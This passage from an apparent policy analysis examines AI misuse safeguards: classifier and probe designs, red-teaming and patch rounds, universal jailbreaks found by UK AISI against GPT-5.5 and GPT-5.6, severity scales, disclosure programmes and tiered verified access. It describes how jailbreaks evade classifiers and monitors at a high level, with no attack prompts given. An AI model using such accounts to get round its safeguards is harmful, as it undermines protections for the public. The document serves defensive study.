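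In the final version a probe takes over the first check. While the guarded model writes an answer, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies these by a set of learned weights and adds them up:

p(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The model already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token and a small separate classifier takes 8 billion. They average the scores over several neighbouring tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger a block.

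The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The system then combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Universal jailbreaks | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Cost (first design = 100) |
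|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design: separate input and output classifiers | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | None at full detail in the paid programme; experts outside it found some | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

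Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as the model it guards, down from 23.7% for the 2025 system. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours testing the final system.

The fall in computing cost is large and hard to doubt. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is estimated from very few vulnerabilities. If the final system had been as breakable as the first design, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with roughly a 12% chance of finding one or none, assuming each find is independent. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, which is firmer evidence that the new design is better. Cunningham and colleagues also gave the testers of the last two systems more help, including sample questions with grading guides,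 which should have made those systems easier to break.

Anthropic also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop, compared with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the first design refused 0.073% of live traffic, so by their figures the drop is about a third.

Paid red-teamers found no universal jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers from the system in the table's third row, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. The "none" in the last row therefore means only that the people who tested that system found none in 1,736 hours.

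### Retraining during a pause

None of the steps above requires a new frontier model. The developer uses existing models to write the examples and fine-tunes a small model to do the checking. Sharma and colleagues chose this approach partly because it doesn't change the guarded model's training. They had tried training a model to resist jailbreaks that had already succeeded, but the resistance didn't carry over reliably, for instance from ordinary text to computer code.

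As with refusal training, whether developers could keep training classifiers during a pause depends on how the pause is worded. A halt to training models more capable than today's best would not cover classifiers, since they are much weaker than the models they guard. A halt to all training would need an exception for "safety models", with some limit on their size or capability, because training a small classifier uses the same infrastructure as training a small general-purpose model.

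The small general-purpose models that classifiers are built from also matter. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced their exchange classifier with a two-classifier system, they cut compute by a factor of 5.4. A factor of about three came from the updated second classifier, which they built from Haiku 4.5 instead of Haiku 3.5. They credit both the newer model and improvements to the software pipeline, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. But a pause that froze small models along with large ones would probably slow progress on classifiers.

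Classifier performance also depends on size. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from models of five sizes and found that the larger ones caught more jailbreaks at the same rate of false positives. Larger classifiers also made fewer mistakes on difficult chemistry, and they expect such mistakes to decrease as models improve. A freeze would limit these gains, but the limit is high because a developer willing to pay could use a much larger classifier than it does now. If small models could keep improving while the frontier stood still, the capability gap between a classifier and the model it guards would also narrow, and that gap presumably causes some of the misses.

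Some of Anthropic's suggested improvements would involve the guarded model itself, such as feeding the classifier's signals into how the model generates answers and training the model to resist attempts to disguise harmful output. Both might still be possible with a frozen model, although the second would require training it further.

### How much would have carried over anyway

Because classifiers are separate from the model they guard, they are easy to retrain and easy to move to another model. The developer keeps the constitution, the examples and the training method whichever model it is selling. Between the 2025 and 2026 papers, Anthropic's classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5. Over the same period, Anthropic greatly reduced the compute they needed and the classifiers blocked fewer harmless requests, all while the company kept releasing new models.

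There is also some indirect evidence on robustness. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system guarding Opus 4 with one guarding Sonnet 3.7, and argued that the difference between the models shouldn't affect the comparison much, because the classifier mostly determines how robust the whole system is. They based this argument on the earlier paper's results and didn't test it separately. If they are right, a developer can learn a good deal about how robust a classifier will be around the next model by testing it around the current one.

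If classifier improvements mostly carry over to new models, a freeze gains little, as in the previous section's worked example. The probe doesn't transfer, but retraining it for each new model takes little work. A bigger loss is that a more capable model may need new entries in the constitution and a wider safety margin, which the developer then has to start narrowing again. Fable 5's broad biology block was this kind of reset.

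Jailbreaks can also become more useful to attackers when the model improves, even if the classifier works just as well. Bypassing a classifier tends to make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with two attacks on Opus 4, which scored 74.2% on a hard set of science questions without an attack, 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. A stronger model could lose the same share of its ability and still be dangerous. In a freeze, the ability that remains under a given jailbreak stays at today's level. Attackers could still find a jailbreak that degrades the answers less, and the gap between the two attacks' scores suggests that this is possible.

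So the classifier and its training data probably carry over well from one model to the next, and better than the settings that fit them to a particular model. On this evidence, a pause would mainly give developers time to tune those settings.

### What more time could buy

The most direct way to improve a classifier is to improve its training data. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers improved as they added training examples and more ways of varying them. Including examples of permitted content improved robustness by over 40%, because a classifier trained on harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking it. They also describe a simple loop in which the developer looks at what the classifier wrongly blocks, adds those topics to the permitted list and retrains. Each round takes time but requires no new ideas. When Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5, it cut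 biology handovers by about 85% in its own tests, with the model unchanged.

Adding training data eventually stops improving a classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on about a quarter of the available examples and found that adding more made no difference. A separate classifier has far more capacity to learn from extra examples, but its performance must also level off at some point, and neither paper reports where.

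A developer can use a more accurate classifier either to block fewer harmless requests while catching the same amount of harm, or to catch more harm without blocking more harmless requests. Only the second use makes the model harder to misuse. In the invented example above, the old classifier caught 95 of the 100 harmful requests and blocked 1,000 harmless ones. A better classifier might catch 99 while still blocking only 1,000 harmless requests.

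Companies have good commercial reasons to prefer reducing false positives, which customers notice, over blocking more jailbreaks, which customers rarely notice. The changes between the prototype and the later 2025 version mostly reduced refusals, since a 44% refusal rate was unsustainable, though robustness improved as well. During a pause, with no new model to attract customers, a developer might feel more pressure to reduce false positives on the existing one. A pause intended to reduce misuse would then need some agreement on how to divide classifier improvements between fewer false positives and greater robustness, such as a minimum red-teaming standard that classifiers must meet before developers reduce their safety margins.

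Tuning can't remove every false positive. A professional security tester and a criminal may ask for the same exploit in the same words, and Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission. A classifier whose only input is the conversation can't detect this difference. The company expects to keep blocking such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

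Extra time also helps less if the developer spends it on its own test set. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying on computer-generated attacks can produce a classifier that does well on little besides those attacks, and they recommend regular testing by people. The examples that improve a classifier most are probably those its builders failed to imagine, which have to come from someone trying to break it.

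## Red-teaming and patching, round by round

Developers get such examples by having people attack their safeguards. A tester searches for a jailbreak and reports it. The developer reproduces it, patches the safeguards, and has the tester try again in a retest. The developer also runs a regression test, replaying older jailbreaks and ordinary requests to check that the patch hasn't reopened an old gap or started blocking harmless work. During a training pause, a developer could repeat this process many more times with the same model. The extra rounds would help a lot if each one made the next jailbreak harder to find, and much less if testers kept finding new ones at the same speed.

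### How long each step takes

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, gives the fullest public account of the search step. Four private red-teaming firms had access from 3 June, and UK AISI, the British government body that tests frontier models, did several rounds of its own. OpenAI also ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, or about a month on 1,000 of them.

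OpenAI let the outside testers read the reasoning of the AI monitor that judges whether an answer is harmful, and see at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An attacker wouldn't have this access, so defenders have an easier search, which Anderson argues they need to gain on attackers. Many of the private testers also return for successive launches, and OpenAI notes that they don't start from scratch with each new model, so some of the search effort carries over.

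Next, staff have to reproduce what the testers report. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so a jailbreak that worked once may not work reliably. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI counted a jailbreak as universal if it drew forbidden answers on several different test requests. It then tried those jailbreaks in longer tests where the model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with software tools. OpenAI considers this kind of misuse the most urgent to block. It gives no figure for how long the checking takes.

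OpenAI gives before-and-after results on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, for the best jailbreak that its automated search found. With the safeguards off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the same model without the jailbreak, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. The two attacks that Anthropic's researchers tried on Opus 4 reduced that model's performance much more. With the safeguards on, the attacker could solve 10.0% of the tasks in the first internal campaign. OpenAI then added protections, and the figure fell to 0%. OpenAI had already studied this jailbreak and designed against it, so the result is weak evidence about jailbreaks the company hasn't seen.

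In the clearest published example of patch time, OpenAI fixed a security problem in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and browses websites for a user, within one business day of receiving the report. The report came from US CAISI, the American counterpart of UK AISI, which worked with OpenAI on the product's security in July 2025. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws that could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI first thought the flaws could not be exploited, but then built an attack that worked about half the time, partly with help from ChatGPT Agent itself.

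This is a poor guide to how long jailbreaks take to patch. The flaws put ChatGPT Agent's users at risk, whereas a jailbreak helps a user misuse the model. The flaws were also partly ordinary software faults, which Anthropic considers easier to patch than jailbreaks. CAISI's attack needed several steps to work in sequence, so OpenAI may have had to break only one of them. Changes to classifiers can take much longer. Anthropic, for example, spent several weeks rewriting Fable 5's biology constitution.

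A retest is only useful if the testers get the system that customers will get. That didn't happen with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak against the model's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak produced forbidden content on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for the test, including when the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration fault in the version it gave AISI prevented AISI from checking whether the final setup worked. OpenAI published the card without that check.

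OpenAI did run regression tests on GPT-5.5 with jailbreaks from other outside testers' campaigns. It found that later safeguard versions resisted these better than earlier ones, and it reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. These tests don't show whether the launch version would have stopped AISI's jailbreak, which came from a separate exercise.

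Changes can also make a model worse at something it did well. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added biology training data in areas where earlier models had refused too much or too little. In the company's own tests, the largest GPT-5.6 model, Sol, handled 98.9% of harmless biology requests without refusing, up from 91.7% for GPT-5.5. Its rate of safe answers to the most dangerous requests fell from 95.8% to 94.3%. OpenAI calls this a slight regression, and the figures don't include the classifiers around the model, which may catch some of the failures. Still, the formula for software testing assumes that a fix adds no new weaknesses, and retraining seems to have added a few here.

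### Whether later rounds took longer

If defenders are catching up, testers should need more time to find each new universal jailbreak. The K/T formula predicts how much more. If the failure rate after T hours of testing is K/T, the chance that testers find no new jailbreak between hour T₁ and hour T₂ is (T₁/T₂)ᴷ, so they have an even chance of finding one by hour 2^(1/K) × T₁.

If K is 1, total testing time has to double to give a 50% chance of finding the next jailbreak. If the first took 6 hours, the next would typically take another 6, then 12, then 24, so the slowdown would be obvious after a few rounds. If K is 10, total testing time has to grow by only about 7% for each find, and the wait between finds would take about ten finds to double. So even if jailbreaks take about as long to find for a few rounds, patching could still be making slow progress against a large stock of weaknesses.

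The best sign of safeguards catching up comes from biology. Starting in May 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI probed again, with the two teams meeting about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, roughly one a week. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak that evaded the whole system required sophisticated techniques and set off many flags in OpenAI's monitoring.

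The flags give OpenAI a chance to ban an attacker who is still experimenting. AISI could keep going only because OpenAI had switched off account bans for the test. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger over those months.

OpenAI doesn't report how many hours each jailbreak took, so outsiders can't check the improvement against a formula, and the account comes from the company whose safeguards improved. The account is also evidence about hardening without a freeze, because OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, while the loop was running. It had deliberately not tied the work to any one launch. The gains evidently survived the new models, which suggests that a fairly large share of the hardening carries over from one model to the next, at least in biology.

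UK AISI's cyber rounds on GPT-5.6 were less encouraging. It found universal jailbreaks in every round before launch, including some that let the model complete long tasks in finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The jailbreaks often took only hours to develop and appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive hacking. OpenAI worked to reproduce and patch each jailbreak AISI reported, but AISI expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

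The two system cards don't show whether later rounds took longer. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gives one figure, the six hours. For GPT-5.6, it says only that the jailbreaks often took hours, without giving the number of rounds or the time each took. "Often took hours" would be an odd description if the last rounds had taken weeks, so any increase before launch was probably small.

Comparing GPT-5.5's six hours with GPT-5.6's "hours" doesn't help much either. For GPT-5.6, AISI could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and OpenAI mentions no such access in its account of the GPT-5.5 round. AISI's testers had also had more practice, so the safeguards could have become stronger without the attack taking longer. Attacks seem harder without inside access, since GPT-5.6 Sol held up in the outside test that FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, describes in *Introducing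 the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

Biology may have gone better than cybersecurity for at least two reasons. One is that harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in cybersecurity. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, GPT-5.6's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the harmful biology cases and 80.6% of the cyber ones. If this is the main reason, a pause would harden biology safeguards faster than cyber ones, and extra months might do little for cyber. The other possible reason is that biology had more time. The biology loop ran for about three months, while the private firms testing GPT-5.6 had just over one month before launch. If time made the difference, a pause could bring cyber safeguards to the same point. The published figures fit both explanations.

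### Patching one technique or closing a class

When AISI expected "similar" jailbreaks, it pointed to a limit of the patches. A developer can block one jailbreak and its close copies, or remove a weakness that many jailbreaks share. In Anderson's million-bug system, removing bugs one at a time barely lowers the failure rate, but a single change that removed half of them would halve it. The number of rounds possible in a year-long freeze therefore matters less than how many weaknesses each round removes.

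Some fixes do close a whole class of attacks. Anthropic's exchange classifier did this for attacks that relied on separate checks of the question and the answer. In the 2025 biology loop, AISI found configuration faults that let harmful content get into or out of OpenAI's product without triggering moderation. Correcting such a fault stops every jailbreak that depended on it. Retraining a classifier on known jailbreaks, which OpenAI also did in 2025, is harder to categorise without measuring how well the classifier detects jailbreaks outside its training set.

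In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. They disagree with Google, which has argued that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

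GPT-5.6 is some evidence against the optimistic view, because OpenAI had AISI's examples from each round and large amounts of computing power, and AISI still expected to find more jailbreaks of the same kind. It doesn't refute the view, because OpenAI may not have used the methods Barton-Cooper and Gleave have in mind, or may have blocked some classes of jailbreak and left others open. A fair test would train a classifier on part of a family of jailbreaks, check it on the rest, and then give testers who know the family a fixed number of hours to find a new jailbreak. For its best automated jailbreak, OpenAI reports only that the same attack stopped working.

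A cruder way to close a class of jailbreaks is to block more of the requests that resemble it. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models. Such a broad block can stop jailbreaks that nobody understands yet. OpenAI lets users whose requests are blocked retry on a less capable model, and it plans to reduce the disruption for legitimate users over time. During a pause, a developer could gradually replace the broad block with targeted fixes, but the model would become harder to misuse only if these fixes caught attacks that the broad block had missed.

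### Deciding what to fix first

A developer that gets more reports than its staff can handle needs to rank them, which security teams call triage. 0DIN's count of known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Opus 4.7 suggests that AI developers have this problem too. Ranking is hard when the people involved disagree about what makes a jailbreak serious.

The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed how serious the consequences of that disagreement can be. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, researchers at Amazon and several other companies reportedly jailbroke the model. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". When the company did not immediately fix it and disable access to the model, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic then withdrew it for everyone.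 CNAS considers the severity of the jailbreak still contested.

Anthropic published its draft severity scale the following month. According to Quartz (2026), it was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Besides breadth, staff score capability gain, ease of weaponisation (how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack) and discoverability (how easily an attacker could get the technique). Anthropic adds up the four scores, but if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Staff can raise the calculated level but can't lower it.

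Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious, but one that did the same today would get level 0 because every scanner detects the flaw. If other tools improve during a pause, the ratings of the frozen model's jailbreaks could fall without anyone fixing them. Lower ratings would make sense for deciding what to fix first, but a developer could mistake them for evidence of better safeguards.

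The Frontier Model Forum published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* compares it to CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. It has four scores, each from 0 to 3, under two headings:

- Severity covers capability gain and capability scope. A jailbreak gets 3 for gain if the model can attack about as well as it would without safeguards, and 3 for scope if it works, without a redesign, on at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack.
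- Likelihood covers ease of deployment and ease of discovery. A jailbreak gets 0 for deployment if it needs an expert to steer it, and 0 for discovery if finding it takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure.

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical, and the capability gain score limits how far the others can raise or lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, and the Forum expects developers to handle such cases through their ordinary policies and security ratings. The scale closely resembles Anthropic's, including a comparison with other tools that changes over time. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic helped found the Forum but could not confirm that the company contributed to the scale.

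UK AISI's GPT-5.6 jailbreaks appeared to preserve the model's abilities, which suggests a high score for capability gain. They would probably score low for ease of discovery, because AISI had special access that attackers lack. The combined rating could understate the risk if attackers found a similar jailbreak without that access by putting in more effort.

In *Explained*, an article for the Indian newspaper Business Standard, Kumari reports that the Forum wants the ratings to help organisations identify the most serious weaknesses and prioritise fixes. The framework covers only cyber jailbreaks, so it would not rank a biology jailbreak against a cyber one. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on version 1.0 in the meantime.

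### Reports from outsiders

Developers also learn of jailbreaks from outsiders, and some pay for reports of flaws through bug bounties. Anthropic's first red-teaming of its constitutional classifiers, which offered cash prizes, was an early version of a bug bounty for AI safeguards.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that the arrangements for reporting jailbreaks are failing. In their account, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route. Both run bounties for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but a researcher has to apply, sign a non-disclosure agreement and accept a grade based on undisclosed criteria. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks outside the programme without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several companies' models may not be free to warn the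 other companies.

Other companies often offer no way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these and found them unsuitable because users can't describe the technique or track their reports. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

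They suspect that companies have reasons not to listen. A record that a company knew about a jailbreak could help someone who later sues it for negligence, and admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing for a company that advertises how well its models withstand testing. This account is plausible, but they don't show that either motive explains any particular silence, and an understaffed safety team would also leave emails unanswered. Gleave's organisation also tests models for several of these developers and would probably gain from a larger role for outside testers.

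Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids several of these problems. Anyone can report through HackerOne, a platform for security reports, without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers aren't paid, but they can tell other affected companies and can publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic opened the channel because of the government's intervention over Fable 5, and they want the same arrangement for biological and chemical jailbreaks.

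As a rough estimate from the worked example in the section on arithmetic, the expected number of breaks would eventually fall by half if outside researchers worked as many hours as the developer's own testers and reported everything they found, and the developer fixed it immediately. The freeze reduced breaks by more than half at a carry-over of 0.5, but developers can open a reporting channel without stopping any training. In practice, outside researchers might work far fewer hours, or mostly find jailbreaks that the developer already knows about.

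Secrecy also has a purpose, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge, because criminals can use a published jailbreak until the developer patches it. Software researchers traditionally waited a few months for a fix before publishing. That works well when the fix removes the flaw, but if a developer has patched only one technique, publishing it may help attackers find similar ones. Barton-Cooper and Gleave allow for this to some extent, since they would keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential and let researchers describe their work only at a high level. In September 2025, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far software's disclosure practices suit AI safeguards, according to UK AISI's *Blog*.

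For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse. It would take jailbreak reports all year, verify who submitted them, grade every company's jailbreaks on the same scale, and notify all the affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. Anyone would need these figures to tell whether the patching loop was speeding up during a pause, but developers now publish them only in fragments.

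Parts of such a system exist. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share information since March 2025, according to the Forum's *Publications*. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much the members use it. Software has had a comparable body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into that centre's process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies can still choose whether to take part.

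## Identity checks and tiered access

Because a classifier's only input is the conversation, it can't distinguish a security tester's request from an identical one sent by a criminal. Access rules use information from outside the conversation, such as who the user is, who employs them and which systems they have permission to test.

A user's own account of who they are is weak evidence. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, partly by lying about who they were. Know-your-customer checks are meant to verify such claims before the model acts on them.

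### How a scheme works

The company first verifies the user's identity. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI lets individuals verify themselves and lets businesses apply on behalf of a team. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires identity verification and a paid subscription for its lowest tier of extra access, and also verifies the business for the next tier.

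Next the company has to judge the applicant's purpose, which is harder. A passport doesn't show that a client has hired its holder to attack the client's network. Anthropic relies partly on the type of organisation applying, and it expects individual researchers to have a record of reporting vulnerabilities. OpenAI would like to automate these decisions using objective criteria. Its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) calls it neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally "who gets to defend themselves". Automation would speed up enrolment, but software can check identity much more easily than intentions.

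The company then grants the customer a tier that loosens some safeguards and leaves others in place, and monitors how the customer uses it. Monitoring requires the company to keep some record of conversations, but some customers pay for zero data retention, under which it keeps none. OpenAI warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on use with zero data retention and on use through other companies' platforms, where it may not know who the user is or what they want. Anthropic requires verified users to accept data retention, with a temporary exception for organisations already approved to use its newest models without it.

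The last step is to withdraw access from people who misuse it, which can be done gradually. With Astra, OpenAI refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and its monitors look at more context for high-risk users to catch misuse spread over several conversations. Identity checks also make bans more effective, because a banned user has to find or steal another verified identity, whereas a service that requires only an email address can let them back in within minutes.

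### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the programme as a pilot in February. In April the company said that it would expand the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who gets the most sensitive capabilities. By May the programme had three levels, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out:

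- Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders got the same model with classifiers that blocked less of their work, including malware analysis and checking that a patch works. The safeguards still blocked stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.
- A smaller group, responsible for securing critical infrastructure, got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with authorised red-teaming and penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system with its owner's permission). These users faced stronger verification and tighter account controls.

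OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and didn't expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. From June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on login protections that resist phishing.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has a similar split. Daybreak Blue covers common defensive tasks with the company's main models, and Daybreak Red gives approved organisations specialised cyber models. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported the two tiers in August, along with a model called GPT-5.6-Cyber. By early September, thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* (2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* reports that the company has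 also given NATO, the EU's cyber agency and national agencies in France, Germany and Poland access to its cyber models.

Customers in the top tier now get a more capable model as well as fewer refusals. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers. The company says this model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI added identity and account-security requirements for the release, and the model checks in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour.

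### Anthropic's tiers

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which opened Claude Mythos, the company's most capable family of models for cyber work, to organisations that secure critical software. A separate Cyber Verification Program gave vetted security teams looser safeguards on the Opus and Sonnet models. In October Anthropic merged the two into one programme with three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic, *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

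Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes who can apply and how Anthropic tested the tiers. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten multi-stage cyber operations, five times each, under each tier's safeguards. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) also reports the result without safeguards, which stands in for the top tier.

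| Access | Who can get it | What it allows | Runs blocked | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Anyone | Code review, patching known issues, finding flaws in one's own source code | 100% | 0% |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Also investigating incidents, analysing malware, validating vulnerabilities | 92% | 8% |
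| Red Team | Organisations only | Also authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks | 0% | 68% |
| Specialized | A few organisations authorised to test high-risk systems | Also testing power grids, flight systems, interbank transfers | No safeguards | 67.6% |

On these tasks, a Red Team customer effectively has an unguarded model. The tier does keep some blocks, such as on deploying ransomware, but the test runs triggered none of them, so the results don't show how well those blocks work. Anthropic says the results give it confidence that it can share these capabilities safely with more defenders. The results show that the classifiers don't hinder approved testers, but safety at this tier depends almost entirely on whether Anthropic has approved the right people and notices when they misuse the model.

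Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the top tier, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Existing Glasswing members move into that tier automatically for the models they already use.

### Verified access in biology

The biology schemes are newer. Claude Fable 5 passes professional biology questions to a weaker model, so it is of little use to drug researchers. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the company was building an access programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it expected to open enrolment to scientists soon, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. Anthropic says the resulting Life Sciences Verification Program gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with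 safeguards that allow more biology.

OpenAI runs a parallel scheme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. OpenAI says in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that it reviews governance and safety, including biosafety and security controls, before granting access. Vetting institutions lets OpenAI hold them responsible for their researchers, but it excludes independent scientists and small laboratories that lack formal controls.

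### Why the default model can be stricter

A company that offers verified access can block more on its ordinary service, because professionals who need the blocked help can get it through verification. In the threshold formula from the section on classifiers, C/(C + H), C is the harm from blocking a legitimate request and H is the harm from answering a malicious one. Verified access reduces C, which lowers the threshold for blocking.

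Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer gets 10,000 requests a day for a certain kind of exploit, 9,000 from professionals and 1,000 from criminals. Let H be the harm from answering a criminal and C the harm from refusing a professional. If H is five times C, refusing every request is better only when more than one in six (16.7%) is harmful. Here only 10% are, so the developer should answer them all, which causes 1,000 × 5C = 5,000C of harm.

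Suppose that 90% of the professionals are verified and 1% of the criminals slip through. The verified tier receives 8,100 legitimate requests and 10 harmful ones, so the developer should answer them. The ordinary service receives 900 legitimate requests and 990 harmful ones, so more than half are harmful and the developer should block them. The total loss falls to 900C from blocking legitimate requests plus 50C from answering harmful ones, less than a fifth of what it was.

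Most of this gain depends on how many professionals enrol. If only half get verified, 18% of the requests to the ordinary service are harmful, barely enough to justify blocking them, and the total cost falls only to 4,550C. The developer would still stop almost all the harmful requests, but blocking 4,500 legitimate ones a day would cancel most of the benefit.

Companies sometimes use tiered access to loosen the default limits. Anthropic did this with Fable 5.1, which anyone can use to find software vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. This is partly why the company's newest cyber safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests.

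### Where the checks break

False accounts are the easiest way around a ban or a regional restriction. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and the companies reached it through services that resell access. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the data collection with ordinary customers' requests, which made it harder to detect. These were ordinary accounts, and faking a verified business would take more work. But the case shows that banning an account achieves little when its anonymous owner has thousands more.

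Criminals can also take over an account that has already passed the checks. At any fixed rate of takeover, the expected number of losses grows in proportion to the number of approved organisations. If, for illustration, each organisation had a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of an account to an attacker, the developer should expect two such losses a year with 2,000 organisations and 20 with 20,000. The developer can remove weaknesses that red-teaming finds, but each new customer adds another possible way in. The requirement for phishing-resistant logins addresses this risk directly, and monitoring can limit the damage when an attacker still gets in.

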